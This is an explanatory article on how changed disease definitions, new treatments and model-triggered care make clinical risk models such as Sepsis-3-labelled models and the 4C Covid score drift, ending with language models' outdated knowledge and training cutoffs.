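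Suppose two patients have pneumonia. One has a temperature of 38.6°C and a pulse of 104, and all her organs work normally. She has sepsis under the 1991 criteria but not under Sepsis-3. The other has a normal temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count, but the infection has reduced his platelets to 90,000 per microlitre, which is worth two SOFA points. He has sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under the 1991 criteria. Neither patient's record changes when the hospital switches definitions.

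Patients like the second one are fairly common in intensive care. Singer and colleagues cite a study from Australia and New Zealand in which one in eight patients with an infection and new organ failure met fewer than two SIRS criteria.

Sanchez-Pinto, Bennett and colleagues (2024) derived the new criteria for children in *Development and Validation of the Phoenix Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis*. They used data from over three million hospital visits to find the signs of organ failure that best predicted death in hospital. Among children with suspected infection, a Phoenix score of 2 or more had a higher positive predictive value than the 2005 criteria and identified a similar or larger share of the children who died.

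### How many patients change label

*Accuracy of the Identification and Prognosis Prediction of SOFA-Based Sepsis-3* applied Sepsis-2 and Sepsis-3 to 481 emergency patients with confirmed infections.

| | Sepsis under Sepsis-3 | No sepsis under Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis under Sepsis-2 | 259 | 29 |
| No sepsis under Sepsis-2 | 80 | 113 |

The number of patients with sepsis rose from 288 to 339, an increase of 51, but 109 patients changed label. An operator who tracked only the rate of sepsis would see less than half of the change. Tracking the death rate among patients with sepsis wouldn't reveal the change either, because it was about 28.5% under both definitions.

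Sepsis-3 doesn't always enlarge the group. In *Comparative Analyses of the Impact of Different Criteria for Sepsis Diagnosis*, 125 of 129 patients who developed an infection after bleeding around the brain had sepsis under the 1991 criteria, but only 60 did under Sepsis-3. In contrast, *Incidences of community onset severe sepsis, Sepsis-3 sepsis, and bacteremia in Sweden* found 276 cases of severe sepsis and 838 of Sepsis-3 per 100,000 people in the same population, mainly because Sepsis-3 is less strict about breathing problems. The results differ partly because Sepsis-3 can be narrower than the 1991 criteria, which don't require organ failure, and broader than severe sepsis, which does. But Sepsis-3 enlarged the group of emergency patients even compared with ordinary Sepsis-2, perhaps because nine in ten had a respiratory infection and low oxygen counts towards SOFA.

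Sometimes Sepsis-2 and Sepsis-3 identify nearly the same patients. *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units* reports an 81% overlap between them and cites an English study that found 92%. Intensive care patients are so ill that most of them meet any definition. Even so, *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients* found that among 1,081 patients with an infection on admission to intensive care, 90% had sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 60% under the research cohort's own definition. The two labels agreed for 64% of patients. Because agreement varies this much between studies, a hospital has to re-label its own records to correct for a change in definition.

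The change for children can be larger. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of 2005 and 2024 diagnostic criteria for early identification*, studied 240 children in a Beijing intensive care unit who all had sepsis under the 2005 criteria. Only 80 also met the 2024 Phoenix criteria. Of the 160 who lost the diagnosis, 27 had been in septic shock under the 2005 criteria. Because every child in the study already met the 2005 criteria, it could not find children who would gain the diagnosis under Phoenix.

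Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.161 across three categories (no sepsis, sepsis without shock, and shock). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Everyone in the study had sepsis under the old criteria, so kappa for a yes-or-no diagnosis would be exactly zero however well the definitions agreed in the wider population. The reported kappa is therefore weak evidence about how often the two definitions disagree in general.

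The task force wanted the new criteria to be more specific, so fewer diagnoses don't mean that the criteria are wrong. However, *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children* reports that among 6,232 children with suspected sepsis, almost half of those who died in hospital didn't meet the Phoenix criteria.

### One model scored under three definitions

The best evidence on model performance comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated the second version of the Early Detection of Sepsis Model, sold by the health-record company Epic. In May 2025, 78 healthcare organisations were using this version. The hospital group Mass General Brigham trained it on about 250,000 visits from 2023, with Sepsis-3 as the outcome. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in the group's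 hospitals every 15 minutes. Clinicians didn't see the scores, so the model couldn't influence treatment.

Dutta and colleagues then labelled the same 198,494 visits three ways. Besides Sepsis-3, they used a version of SEP-1, the US standard for hospital quality reporting, which requires SIRS and organ failure. They also used the Adult Sepsis Event, a definition for public health surveillance based on organ failure and sustained antibiotic treatment.

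| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Dutta and colleagues don't report how many patients met more than one definition, but their counts imply that Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 disagree about at least 3,466 visits. The gap is proportionally widest for emergency patients sent home. Of 135,163 such visits, 374 counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, 44 under SEP-1 and 6 under the Adult Sepsis Event.

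The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, a definition it had never been trained on. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against the share of cases found, was highest for Sepsis-3. But random guessing gets an AUPRC about equal to the rate of the disease, so the baseline is lower for definitions that fewer patients meet. The model's AUPRC was about 13 times the sepsis rate under SEP-1 and about 8 times under Sepsis-3. The paper's summary that performance was "highest for Sepsis-3" therefore depends on the measure.

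Precision at a fixed cut-off changed more clearly. A score of 9 or higher flagged 21.2% of visits, or about 42,000, and 11.4% of those had Sepsis-3. There were only 2,366 SEP-1 cases in total, so precision under SEP-1 could not have exceeded about 5.6% at this cut-off. Dutta and colleagues report 6.8% for SEP-1, which must come from a higher cut-off. Switching from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 with the same flags therefore at least halves precision, while AUROC rises.

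The different rates of sepsis could alone explain the differences in calibration error. If the scores are too high for every group of patients, the calibration error equals the average score minus the observed rate. An average score of 8% would give errors of about 0.05, 0.07 and 0.06, which match the table. The model was also poorly calibrated to begin with, since an error of 0.05 is larger than the 2.9% rate of the disease it was trained to predict.

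The definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times, which complicates the comparison. The median time from arrival to onset was 5.8 hours under SEP-1, 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 1.7 under the Adult Sepsis Event. Dutta and colleagues calculated precision and recall from each patient's highest score before onset. If they calculated the AUROC from the same scores, some of its variation between definitions comes from how long the model had to observe each patient.

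Measuring the effect of a new definition requires labelling the same patients under both definitions. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* tested one model on two Dutch hospital datasets. The model's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 with Sepsis-2 labels and 0.70 with Sepsis-3 labels, but the patients came from different hospitals, so the results don't show how much of the gap the definition caused.

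*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) compared three definitions of when Sepsis-3 begins: at the organ failure, at the suspicion of infection, or at whichever comes first. The study retrained three types of model for each definition, and AUROC varied by up to 6 points between definitions, compared with 1 to 5 points between models. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of admission, so each definition removed different patients. When the strictest exclusion was applied to all three definitions, the range for one neural network shrank from about 6 points to about 1, so most of the apparent effect of the definition came from the choice of patients.

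### When the ranking survives and calibration fails

Suppose a narrower definition no longer counts the milder cases among the thousand patients as ill. The number of ill patients falls from 120 to 60 in the flagged group, and from 40 to 14 among the others.

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ill among the 200 flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Ill among the 800 others | 40 | 14 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
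| Average predicted risk | 16% | 16% |
| Observed rate | 16% | 7.4% |
| Precision | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 84.6% |

For a score with only two values, AUROC depends on the gap between the shares of ill and healthy patients that the model flags. The flagged share rises from 75% to 81% among ill patients and from 9.5% to 15% among healthy patients. Both rise by about six points, so AUROC hardly changes. Wan and colleagues note that ROC curves depend only on the order of the predictions, so they may carry no information about calibration. In this example, the model predicts twice the actual risk for flagged patients and nearly three times the actual risk for the others.

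If doctors use the score to see the highest-scoring patients first, the model is as useful as before. If they treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, they will treat 200 patients whose actual risk under the new definition is 30%.

The operator can correct the scores by re-labelling old records, without refitting the model or waiting for new patients. In the re-labelled cases, a score of 60% now corresponds to a 30% risk, and a score of 5% to a 1.75% risk. Some revisions also make the model rank patients less accurately. When the number of ill patients fell only in the flagged group, from 120 to 60, AUROC dropped to 0.72, and correcting the two scores would not restore it.

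Calibration can also shift in hospital data while ranking stays stable. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. No model's AUROC changed significantly between years, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. Labels for those two conditions came from the diagnosis codes that staff assigned at discharge, while those for kidney injury came from fixed clinical criteria. Changes in coding habits could therefore be the cause, but the study doesn't establish this. Kidney injury was also much more common, at 16% and 23% of cases compared with about 1% to 2% for the others, which makes its calibration curves less noisy. The shifts didn't reduce the models' estimated benefit for clinical decisions.

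### A lower threshold for high blood pressure

In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 mm Hg. Unlike the change to Sepsis-3, this revision only adds people to the diagnosed group, because anyone above the old threshold is also above the new one.

Suppose a model was trained under the old threshold to predict whether an adult will have hypertension at the next visit. Of 1,000 adults, 300 reach 140/90 and another 150 fall between the two thresholds. The new threshold raises the rate of hypertension from 30% to 45%, but the model's average prediction stays at 30%. The model may still rank the adults fairly well, because people just below the old threshold probably had higher scores than people with normal blood pressure.

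The hospital can easily re-label the patients if it stored their readings. If it stored only "yes" or "no" under the old threshold, it can't tell the 150 people between the two thresholds from the 550 with lower readings, so it can't convert the old labels.

### When the codes are inputs too

In October 2015, the US healthcare system replaced the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) with ICD-10, which has about five times as many diagnosis codes. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, cite a finding that 27% of the old codes had convoluted translations and 3% had no translation.

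A study used insurance claims from patients with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure or stroke 90, 180 or 360 days ahead. One neural network was trained only on patients with prediction dates up to the end of 2013. Its monthly AUROC declined gradually at first, then dropped quickly between October and December 2015.

The transition affected the model's inputs as well as its labels, so it was not a pure concept shift. Diagnosis codes determined who had the outcome, and codes from earlier visits were among the model's main inputs. Lee and colleagues had translated the old codes with the official mapping and kept only the first three characters, yet some codes became roughly twice as frequent or more after the transition. These included the code for chronic ischaemic heart disease, which is closely related to both outcomes. A label-free monitor that tracked code frequencies could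 have raised an alarm.

The timing suggests that the change in input codes reduced performance more than the change in outcome codes. Lee and colleagues grouped the monthly results by prediction date, and the diagnosis came at least 90 days later. The outcomes were therefore already in the new codes for predictions from early July 2015 onwards, and even earlier with the longer windows. If the new outcome codes had been the main problem, AUROC should have dropped sharply by July at the latest. It dropped in October, when the first new codes entered the inputs. This evidence is indirect, and a cleaner test would require coders to assign both old and new codes to the same records.

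Lee and colleagues also re-weighted the older patients so that their codes resembled those of the newer patients. For heart failure, this raised AUPRC by less than two points for most network types. Re-weighting could not have recovered any loss caused by the new outcome codes.

### Why each label needs the version of its definition

Outcome labels can help detect a change in definition only if they are assigned using the new definition. Dutta and colleagues point out that SEP-1, which uses the older SIRS criteria, is still the mandatory standard for quality reporting in the US, years after Sepsis-3 appeared. A hospital might therefore take its labels from the quality office while its doctors diagnose sepsis by the newer definition.

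Suppose a monitor compares the predictions for the thousand patients with the old labels every month. It will report a precision of 60% and an accuracy of 88%, but under the definition that the doctors use, these are 30% and 84.6%. Detectors that track the model's errors also won't raise an alarm, even with more labels of the same kind, because the link between the inputs and the old labels hasn't changed.

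An unrecorded switch between definitions causes a different problem. If half of the month's labels follow the old definition and half follow the new one, the measured precision is 45%, which is wrong under both. A detector may raise an alarm, and staff may look for a change in the patients when only the definition has changed. A model refitted on the mixed labels would learn the same incorrect 45% as the risk for flagged patients.

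A definition's name doesn't identify which version was used. *Comparative Analyses of the Impact of Different Criteria for Sepsis Diagnosis* tried two ways of scoring the circulation part of SOFA. Each identified 60 patients with sepsis, but only 49 patients were in both groups, so a monitor that tracked the rate of sepsis would have shown no change. The source of the label matters too. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a review of sepsis recognition in children, describes a study of 706 children who had sepsis according to their clinician, the consensus criteria, or both. Only 301 met both standards, and agreement ranged from 31% to 85% between regions.

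A label record should therefore include the definition and its year, the version of the code that applied it, the source of the diagnosis and the date. It should also keep the underlying measurements so that patients can be re-labelled after the next revision. For children, *phoenix* provides open code in R and Python for applying the Phoenix criteria consistently to different hospital databases. But code can't supply missing measurements, and a high proportion of the data was missing in the external validation of the Phoenix score. Discharge codes are even harder to convert because, as Cabanillas Silva and colleagues note, they don't record when the condition began.

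When a definition changes, the operator can label the same month of patients under both versions. If precision is 60% under the old version and 30% under the new one, the definition accounts for the difference. If precision under the new version later falls to 20%, the definition can't be the reason, and the operator should look for a change in the patients or their treatment.

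## New treatments, seen in cohorts before and after

An analyst can apply a new definition of sepsis to last year's records, but those records can't show who would have survived with a drug that didn't exist yet. Evidence on new treatments therefore comes from comparing patients treated before the drug arrived with patients treated afterwards. The two groups' inputs don't match exactly, so differences between the patients may explain part of any difference in outcomes.

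Covid-19 is the best-documented case. Researchers fitted mortality scores to patients from the first months of 2020. Within two years, hospitals had dexamethasone (a corticosteroid that dampens inflammation), vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a milder variant of the virus had emerged.

### Why the score predicts too many deaths

A score gives each patient the risk of dying under the care that was usual when its builders collected the data. If doctors then start using a better treatment, the same age, oxygen level and blood values carry a lower risk, and the score doesn't know. Suppose the outcome for the thousand patients is death in hospital. The model still predicts 160 deaths, and cohort studies compare that number with the actual count:

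O:E = observed deaths / sum of the predicted risks

An observed-to-expected ratio below 1 means that the model overpredicts. The ratio is an average, so studies also report the calibration slope b, from fitting

log-odds of death = a + b · (predicted log-odds)

where the log-odds of a risk p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread out correctly. Below 1 they are too extreme, as when a model gives nearly 100% to patients of whom 75% have the outcome, an example from *Perioperative risk scores*. Calibration-in-the-large is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1, and it is negative when the model overpredicts.

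| | Old care | Everyone's risk falls by a third | Only the flagged patients' risk falls, by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Observed deaths | 160 | 107 | 100 |
| O:E | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

A treatment that lowers every patient's risk of death by the same proportion hardly changes how patients rank by risk, so AUROC stays almost the same even when a third of the predicted deaths don't occur. A treatment that mainly helps high-risk patients also narrows the gap in risk between them and other patients. Dexamethasone is closer to this second kind, because doctors give it to patients who need oxygen.

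### The 4C score from the first wave to Omicron

Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) developed the 4C (Coronavirus Clinical Characterisation Consortium) Mortality Score in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*. The score adds up points for eight items, including age, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and two blood tests, to a total between 0 and 21. They fitted it to 35,463 patients in England, Scotland and Wales, of whom 32.2% died, and checked it on 22,361 patients who joined the study between 21 May and 29 June 2020.

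Three later studies cover the changes in treatment. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* (Knight, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) followed the British second wave. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* (Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues, 2026) used records from seven Colombian hospitals. *Is the 4C Score Still a Valid Item to Predict In-Hospital Mortality* (De Vito, Colpani and colleagues, 2023) studied one Italian hospital when Omicron was dominant.

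| Cohort | Patients | Died | O:E | Slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, May–June 2020 | 22,361 | 30.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Britain, August 2020–February 2021 | 76,588 | 25% | slightly above 1 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Colombia, March 2020–September 2021 | 7,973 | 11.3% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Italy, January–July 2022 | 1,186 | 13.5% | 0.51 | not reported | 0.78 |

Surprisingly, the score didn't overpredict deaths in the British second wave, even though 54% of patients received corticosteroids, compared with 12% in the original cohort. Calibration-in-the-large was 0.12, so the odds of death were about 13% higher than predicted. The abstract gives a death rate of 17.4%, which leaves out 5,630 patients who died after going to intensive care or onto a ventilator. Including them brings the total to 18,211 deaths, or 25% of patients with a known outcome.

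The paper does not report the Italian O:E ratio, but it can be calculated from the paper's counts. The expected deaths come from the death rates in the original study's four bands of points.

| Points | Patients | Original death rate | Expected deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 137 | 1.2% | 2 | 1 |
| 4–8 | 302 | 9.9% | 30 | 13 |
| 9–14 | 596 | 31.4% | 187 | 83 |
| 15 or more | 151 | 61.5% | 93 | 63 |
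| All | 1,186 | | 312 | 160 |

About half the expected deaths occurred, but the AUROC was 0.78, as good as in 2020. De Vito and colleagues conclude that the score "performed well" but warn that death rates were lower than in the original studies. Both statements are true because the score still ranked patients well but was no longer calibrated, as happened with the narrower disease definition. A doctor who reads a score of 12 as roughly a one-in-three chance of death will overestimate the risk by a factor of about two. *External Validation of the 4C Mortality Score and the qSOFA* likewise found an overall AUROC of 0.81 among 685 German patients recruited between November 2020 and March 2022, a period that included the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants.

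### How much of the fall came from different patients

Overall mortality can fall because the mix of patients changes, even if the risk for a given patient stays the same. In the British second wave, the death rates in the four score bands were 1.5%, 9.5%, 32.8% and 63.9%, almost the same as the original rates. The fall in overall mortality from 30% to 25% must therefore have come mostly from a different mix of scores. This was close to a pure covariate shift, so an estimate based only on the scores would have been about right.

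The Italian hospital's patients also had lower scores, with 13% at 15 points or more, compared with 19% in the original validation cohort. But if each score band had kept its original death rate, 26.3% of these patients would still have died. The change in mix therefore explains about 4 percentage points of the fall in mortality from 30.1% to 13.5%, and lower risk within the bands explains the other 13.

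The same calculation for a Swiss hospital gives a more even split. *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* reports 55 deaths among 527 patients, only nine of whom scored 15 or more. Applying the original death rate for each score band gives about 106 expected deaths, or 20.1%. The change in patient mix explains roughly 10 percentage points of the fall in mortality from 30.1% to 10.4%, and lower risk within the bands explains about as much.

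These splits are rough, because the bands are wide. If more of the Italian patients in the 9–14 band had 9 points and fewer had 14, the calculation would count that as lower risk when it is a change in the mix of scores. The Italian patients may also have differed in ways the score doesn't record. Only 32% were short of breath, and 22% caught the virus in hospital, so some were probably there for another illness.

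### What dexamethasone alone could have done

Valderrama-Beltrán and colleagues split their patients at July 2020, when corticosteroids entered routine care in Colombia. The 4C score was better calibrated before that date. Afterwards it overpredicted deaths, especially among high-risk patients, while AUROC showed no clinically meaningful difference. Corticosteroids may explain the change in calibration, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

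But dexamethasone alone can't explain a gap this large. The British RECOVERY trial found that it cut deaths by up to a third among hospitalised patients with severe breathing complications. Even if every patient had received it and deaths had fallen by the full third, O:E would have dropped only to 0.67. It was 0.57 in Colombia, where 87% of patients received the drug, and 0.51 in Italy. Something else must have lowered the risk for a given score, or the score was already too high for these hospitals before any treatment changed.

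Differences between places can be large enough to produce that. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes another Covid-19 mortality model, tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its average O:E was 0.65, but the range to expect in a new cohort was 0.23 to 1.89. Comparing British patients in 2020 with Italian patients in 2022 mixes differences between places with the effect of time. The Colombian study also counted deaths within 30 days of an emergency visit, whereas the original score predicts deaths in hospital.

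Even within one place, several changes happen at the same time. The Italian patients had a milder variant, and 79% of them had received at least one vaccine dose. Of those who had received none, 19% died, compared with 12% of the others. In Singapore, *Utility of ISARIC 4C Mortality Score, Vaccination History, and Anti-S Antibody Titre* found that vaccination was associated with lower odds of severe disease (adjusted odds ratio 0.88).

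De Vito and colleagues list deaths by band for the 328 patients who received an early antiviral and the 858 who didn't. At the original band rates, O:E is about 0.31 for the treated and 0.58 for the untreated. We can't attribute the difference to the drugs, because doctors chose who got them and the patients treated early may have been healthier in other ways. But deaths in the untreated group were also far below the prediction, so antivirals can't be the whole reason for the lower mortality.

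Opposing changes in risk can also cancel out. Knight and colleagues describe the stable British results in the 2021 validation as "perhaps surprising", and note that the Alpha variant, dominant in that wave, may have been deadlier. If so, better treatment lowered the risk for a given score and the virus raised it by a similar amount. Their figures by month and region support the idea that the stability came partly from averaging. In December 2020, calibration-in-the-large rose to 0.27, meaning the odds of death were about 30% higher than predicted, and across regions it ranged from −0.15 to 0.41.

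A before-and-after cohort can show that a score has become wrong, and roughly by how much, but not which change was responsible. A randomised trial can isolate the drug's effect, because both groups face the same variant in the same hospitals at the same time. But trials usually report the average benefit, and correcting a score requires the benefit at each level of risk.

### Recalibrating to a moving target

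Valderrama-Beltrán and colleagues repaired the score for their own patients by fitting a new intercept and slope:

new log-odds = −1.049 + 0.781 · (old log-odds)

Changing the intercept alone wasn't enough, which fits a treatment that helps some patients more than others. The recalibrated score had an O:E and a slope of 1.00. These values are weak evidence of how it will perform in future patients, because the researchers measured them on the same cohort they used for the recalibration, which almost guarantees values near 1.00. Recalibration can't explain the reported rise in AUROC from 0.71 to 0.73, because it keeps the patients in the same order. The gain may come from comparing rounded points with the full equation.

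The repaired score's intercept is also inconsistent. The formula implies about −4.33 for the full equation, but the table of coefficients gives −4.05, which changes the predicted odds of death by a factor of about 1.3.

The study appeared in February 2026, but its latest patients date from September 2021, before Omicron spread. Its authors call for new validation on current patients, and the Italian figures from 2022 support this. Most longitudinal evidence has the same delay, because researchers need time to follow patients, collect outcomes and publish, and care has often changed again by then.

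Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, describe a method meant to use older patients' records without treating them as current. They used data on 166,394 Swedish heart attack patients registered between 2009 and 2017, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest within 90 days of leaving hospital. They re-weighted the older records to resemble the recent ones. Because the rate of cardiac arrest had changed as well as the mix of patients, they also added a variable marking whether a record came from the older or the recent period.

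That variable shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so it would work for a treatment that helps all patients about equally on that scale, but not for one that mainly helps the sickest. In Colombia, this kind of adjustment was the one that failed. The method also needs recent outcomes, so it corrects a model only after the change has shown up in the labels.

### Slow drift in kidney injury and heart surgery

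Covid-19 brought several changes within two years. Hospital care usually changes more slowly, but a model's errors can still become large. Van Calster and colleagues summarise a study by Davis and colleagues, who built models to predict acute kidney injury that begins during a hospital stay. They trained the models on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012.

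AUROC stayed around 0.75, but every type of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, increasingly overestimated risk. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If the average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, O:E would have ended at about 0.81. The actual ratio may have been lower, because patients became older and more had a history of diabetes or cancer, which would tend to raise the predictions. Use of several medications also increased. The study doesn't isolate better care as the cause, and changes in who was in hospital could have contributed.

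The kidney injury models that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues followed in Germany didn't drift in calibration. Their test data covered three years at one hospital and four at the other, compared with nine years for Davis and colleagues, so drift at a similar rate could have been too small to detect. Practice at the German hospitals may also have changed less.

Heart surgery gives the clearest example of inputs and outcomes moving in opposite directions. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after a heart operation. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

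| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| O:E | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Deaths fell by almost a third, but someone watching only the scores would have seen patients becoming riskier and might have expected more deaths. The model's AUROC wouldn't have raised an alarm either, since it varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

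The two trends may share a cause. The researchers who studied these operations suggested that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had made surgeons more willing to operate on riskier patients. If so, better treatment changed P(Y|X) by making each operation safer and changed P(X) by bringing in sicker people. An input alarm would have been justified, but people would probably have taken it to mean that cases had become more dangerous, when the danger had fallen.

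### A drug that changes the predictors

Dexamethasone acts after a hospital has computed the 4C score at admission, but a long-term drug also changes the model's inputs for later predictions. For example, triple modulator therapy for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, combines three drugs that partly restore the faulty protein behind the disease. It improves lung function, a common predictor in survival models for these patients.

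Suppose an old model predicts a 10% risk of death or transplant within two years at 40% of normal lung function and a 4% risk at 60%. If the drug raises a patient's lung function from 40% to 60%, the prediction falls to 4%, which reflects part of the benefit. Whether 4% is right depends on whether 60% reached with the drug is as safe as 60% without it, and the model was not trained on data that could show this. Fewer infections could bring the patient's true risk below 4%, while scarring from earlier years could raise it above 4%, in which case the old model would underpredict.

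An input monitor would notice the jump in lung function, but not whether the predictions were still right.

### When the warning prevents the event

A model can also change outcomes itself, since hospitals often use models to decide who gets extra care. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult topic. If a warning leads to effective care, some of the predicted events never happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes the same point about T-MACS, an algorithm for early diagnosis in emergency departments. Using it can alter both who turns up as a case and how the predictors relate to the outcome.

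In the example of the thousand patients, the outcome could be a complication that good care can prevent. If doctors respond to each of the 200 flags with care that halves the risk, 60 complications occur among the flagged patients instead of 120. These figures are the same as in the original concept shift, where the model's predictions had become wrong, but here the care prompted by the flags has prevented 60 complications.

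Outcome labels reveal a change in both situations but don't show which one occurred. Refitting the model on the new outcomes is the natural repair, but it is harmful in the second situation. The refitted model gives the previously flagged patients a risk of 30%. If the hospital flags patients above 50%, it now flags nobody, the extra care stops, and complications among these patients rise back to 120. Refitting again on those outcomes would bring the flags back.

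There are several ways to measure the model separately from the care that follows it, and each gives up something:

- Run the model silently before anyone uses it, as Mass General Brigham did with the sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues evaluated. This gives a clean figure for that period, which goes out of date like any other.
- Withhold the flag from a random group of patients. To tell a risk of 60% from one of 30% with the usual 80% power, a hospital would need about 42 patients with flags and 42 without. About 13 of the patients without flags would then suffer a complication that the care would have prevented. An ethics committee might accept that if the benefit of the care was in doubt, but hardly once it had been shown.
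- Predict the risk that each patient would have without the care. This needs untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. If doctors act on every flag, there are none, and if they act on some, they probably choose the patients who worry them most. Recording the treatment tells the operator who received it, but not what would have happened otherwise.
- Compare patients just above the cut-off with those just below it. They are nearly alike except for the flag, so a sudden drop in complications at the cut-off suggests that the care works. It needs many patients near the cut-off, and it gives no answer for those with the highest scores.

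The 4C score also has this problem. In their 2021 paper, Knight and colleagues report that its predicted risk guided antiviral treatment across the UK, so the score may have helped prevent some deaths among the patients they tested it on. They caution that a prediction doesn't describe the risk with or without a particular treatment, and add that predicting those two risks is difficult.

A model can instead look more accurate because clinicians act on its predictions. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes Control Tower, which the Mayo Clinic uses to find inpatients who need palliative care. The model was trained to predict consultations with the palliative care team, which monitors its scores, so a high score can prompt the consultation it predicted. The more closely the team followed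 the scores, the more accurate the model would look when measured against consultations, whether or not the patients needed them.

Control Tower's operators monitor the predicted probabilities and 126 input features because they lack true labels. This monitoring exposed a fall in recorded troponin tests, which they traced to a new laboratory code. Consultation records would be easy to add as labels, but they would partly reflect the team's trust in the model. A judgement of need by a clinician who hadn't seen the score would be a better label.

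## Language models and questions whose correct answers have changed

A new drug can change both a patient's risk and the right answer to a question about treatment. Language models keep the facts they learned from their training documents until their developers train them again. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for sacituzumab govitecan in 2025, after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. The wording of a question about treating that cancer hasn't changed, but an older model may still recommend the drug and give reasons that were sound before the change.

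Here the input X is the question and the label Y is the currently correct answer. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, call a fact drifted for a given model if

answer at the end of the model's training data ≠ answer today

Temporal knowledge drift is the error a language model makes when correct answers have changed, and it grows as more answers change. If people keep asking the same questions, this is a pure concept shift, and a monitor that uses only prompts, replies and confidence can't detect it.

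On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 larger ones. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, including 400 about which province an address is in, and gets 380 of those 400 right. If the merger gives all 400 addresses a new province, the 380 correct answers become wrong, and overall accuracy falls by 3.8 percentage points.

### Changed facts, new facts and training cutoffs

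*EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts into three groups by comparing their dates with a model's training cutoff. Stable facts haven't changed, evolved facts were established before the cutoff and have changed since, and uncharted facts first appeared after it.

Uncharted facts, which are new since the model was trained, are easier to monitor than evolved facts, which have changed since then. A question about a new product or event often contains a name that earlier prompts didn't, and the model has no stored answer. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall for world events, accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, and most models refused much more often. An operator can count refusals without labels. With an evolved fact, the model has an answer that used to be correct, so it has no obvious reason to refuse.

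Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. According to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), the reported cutoff for GPT-5 is September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has no public one. But a model's knowledge may stop earlier than the stated date. *Dated Data* (2024) uses the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source actually ends. In its example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff in 2023 whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. One cause is that a web crawl from a given month also contains many older versions of pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs within single models, possibly one for each stage of training. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, because some models give an early date and also make up events from long after their training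 ended.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, grouped medical questions by the year of the current guideline. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the stated knowledge cutoff. One likely reason is that older findings have had more time to spread. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, counted how often the training data of one fully open model mentioned each Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical evidence. The oldest reviews generally had the most mentions. A model can therefore give the older answer even when its training data includes the change.

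### How researchers build and score dated questions

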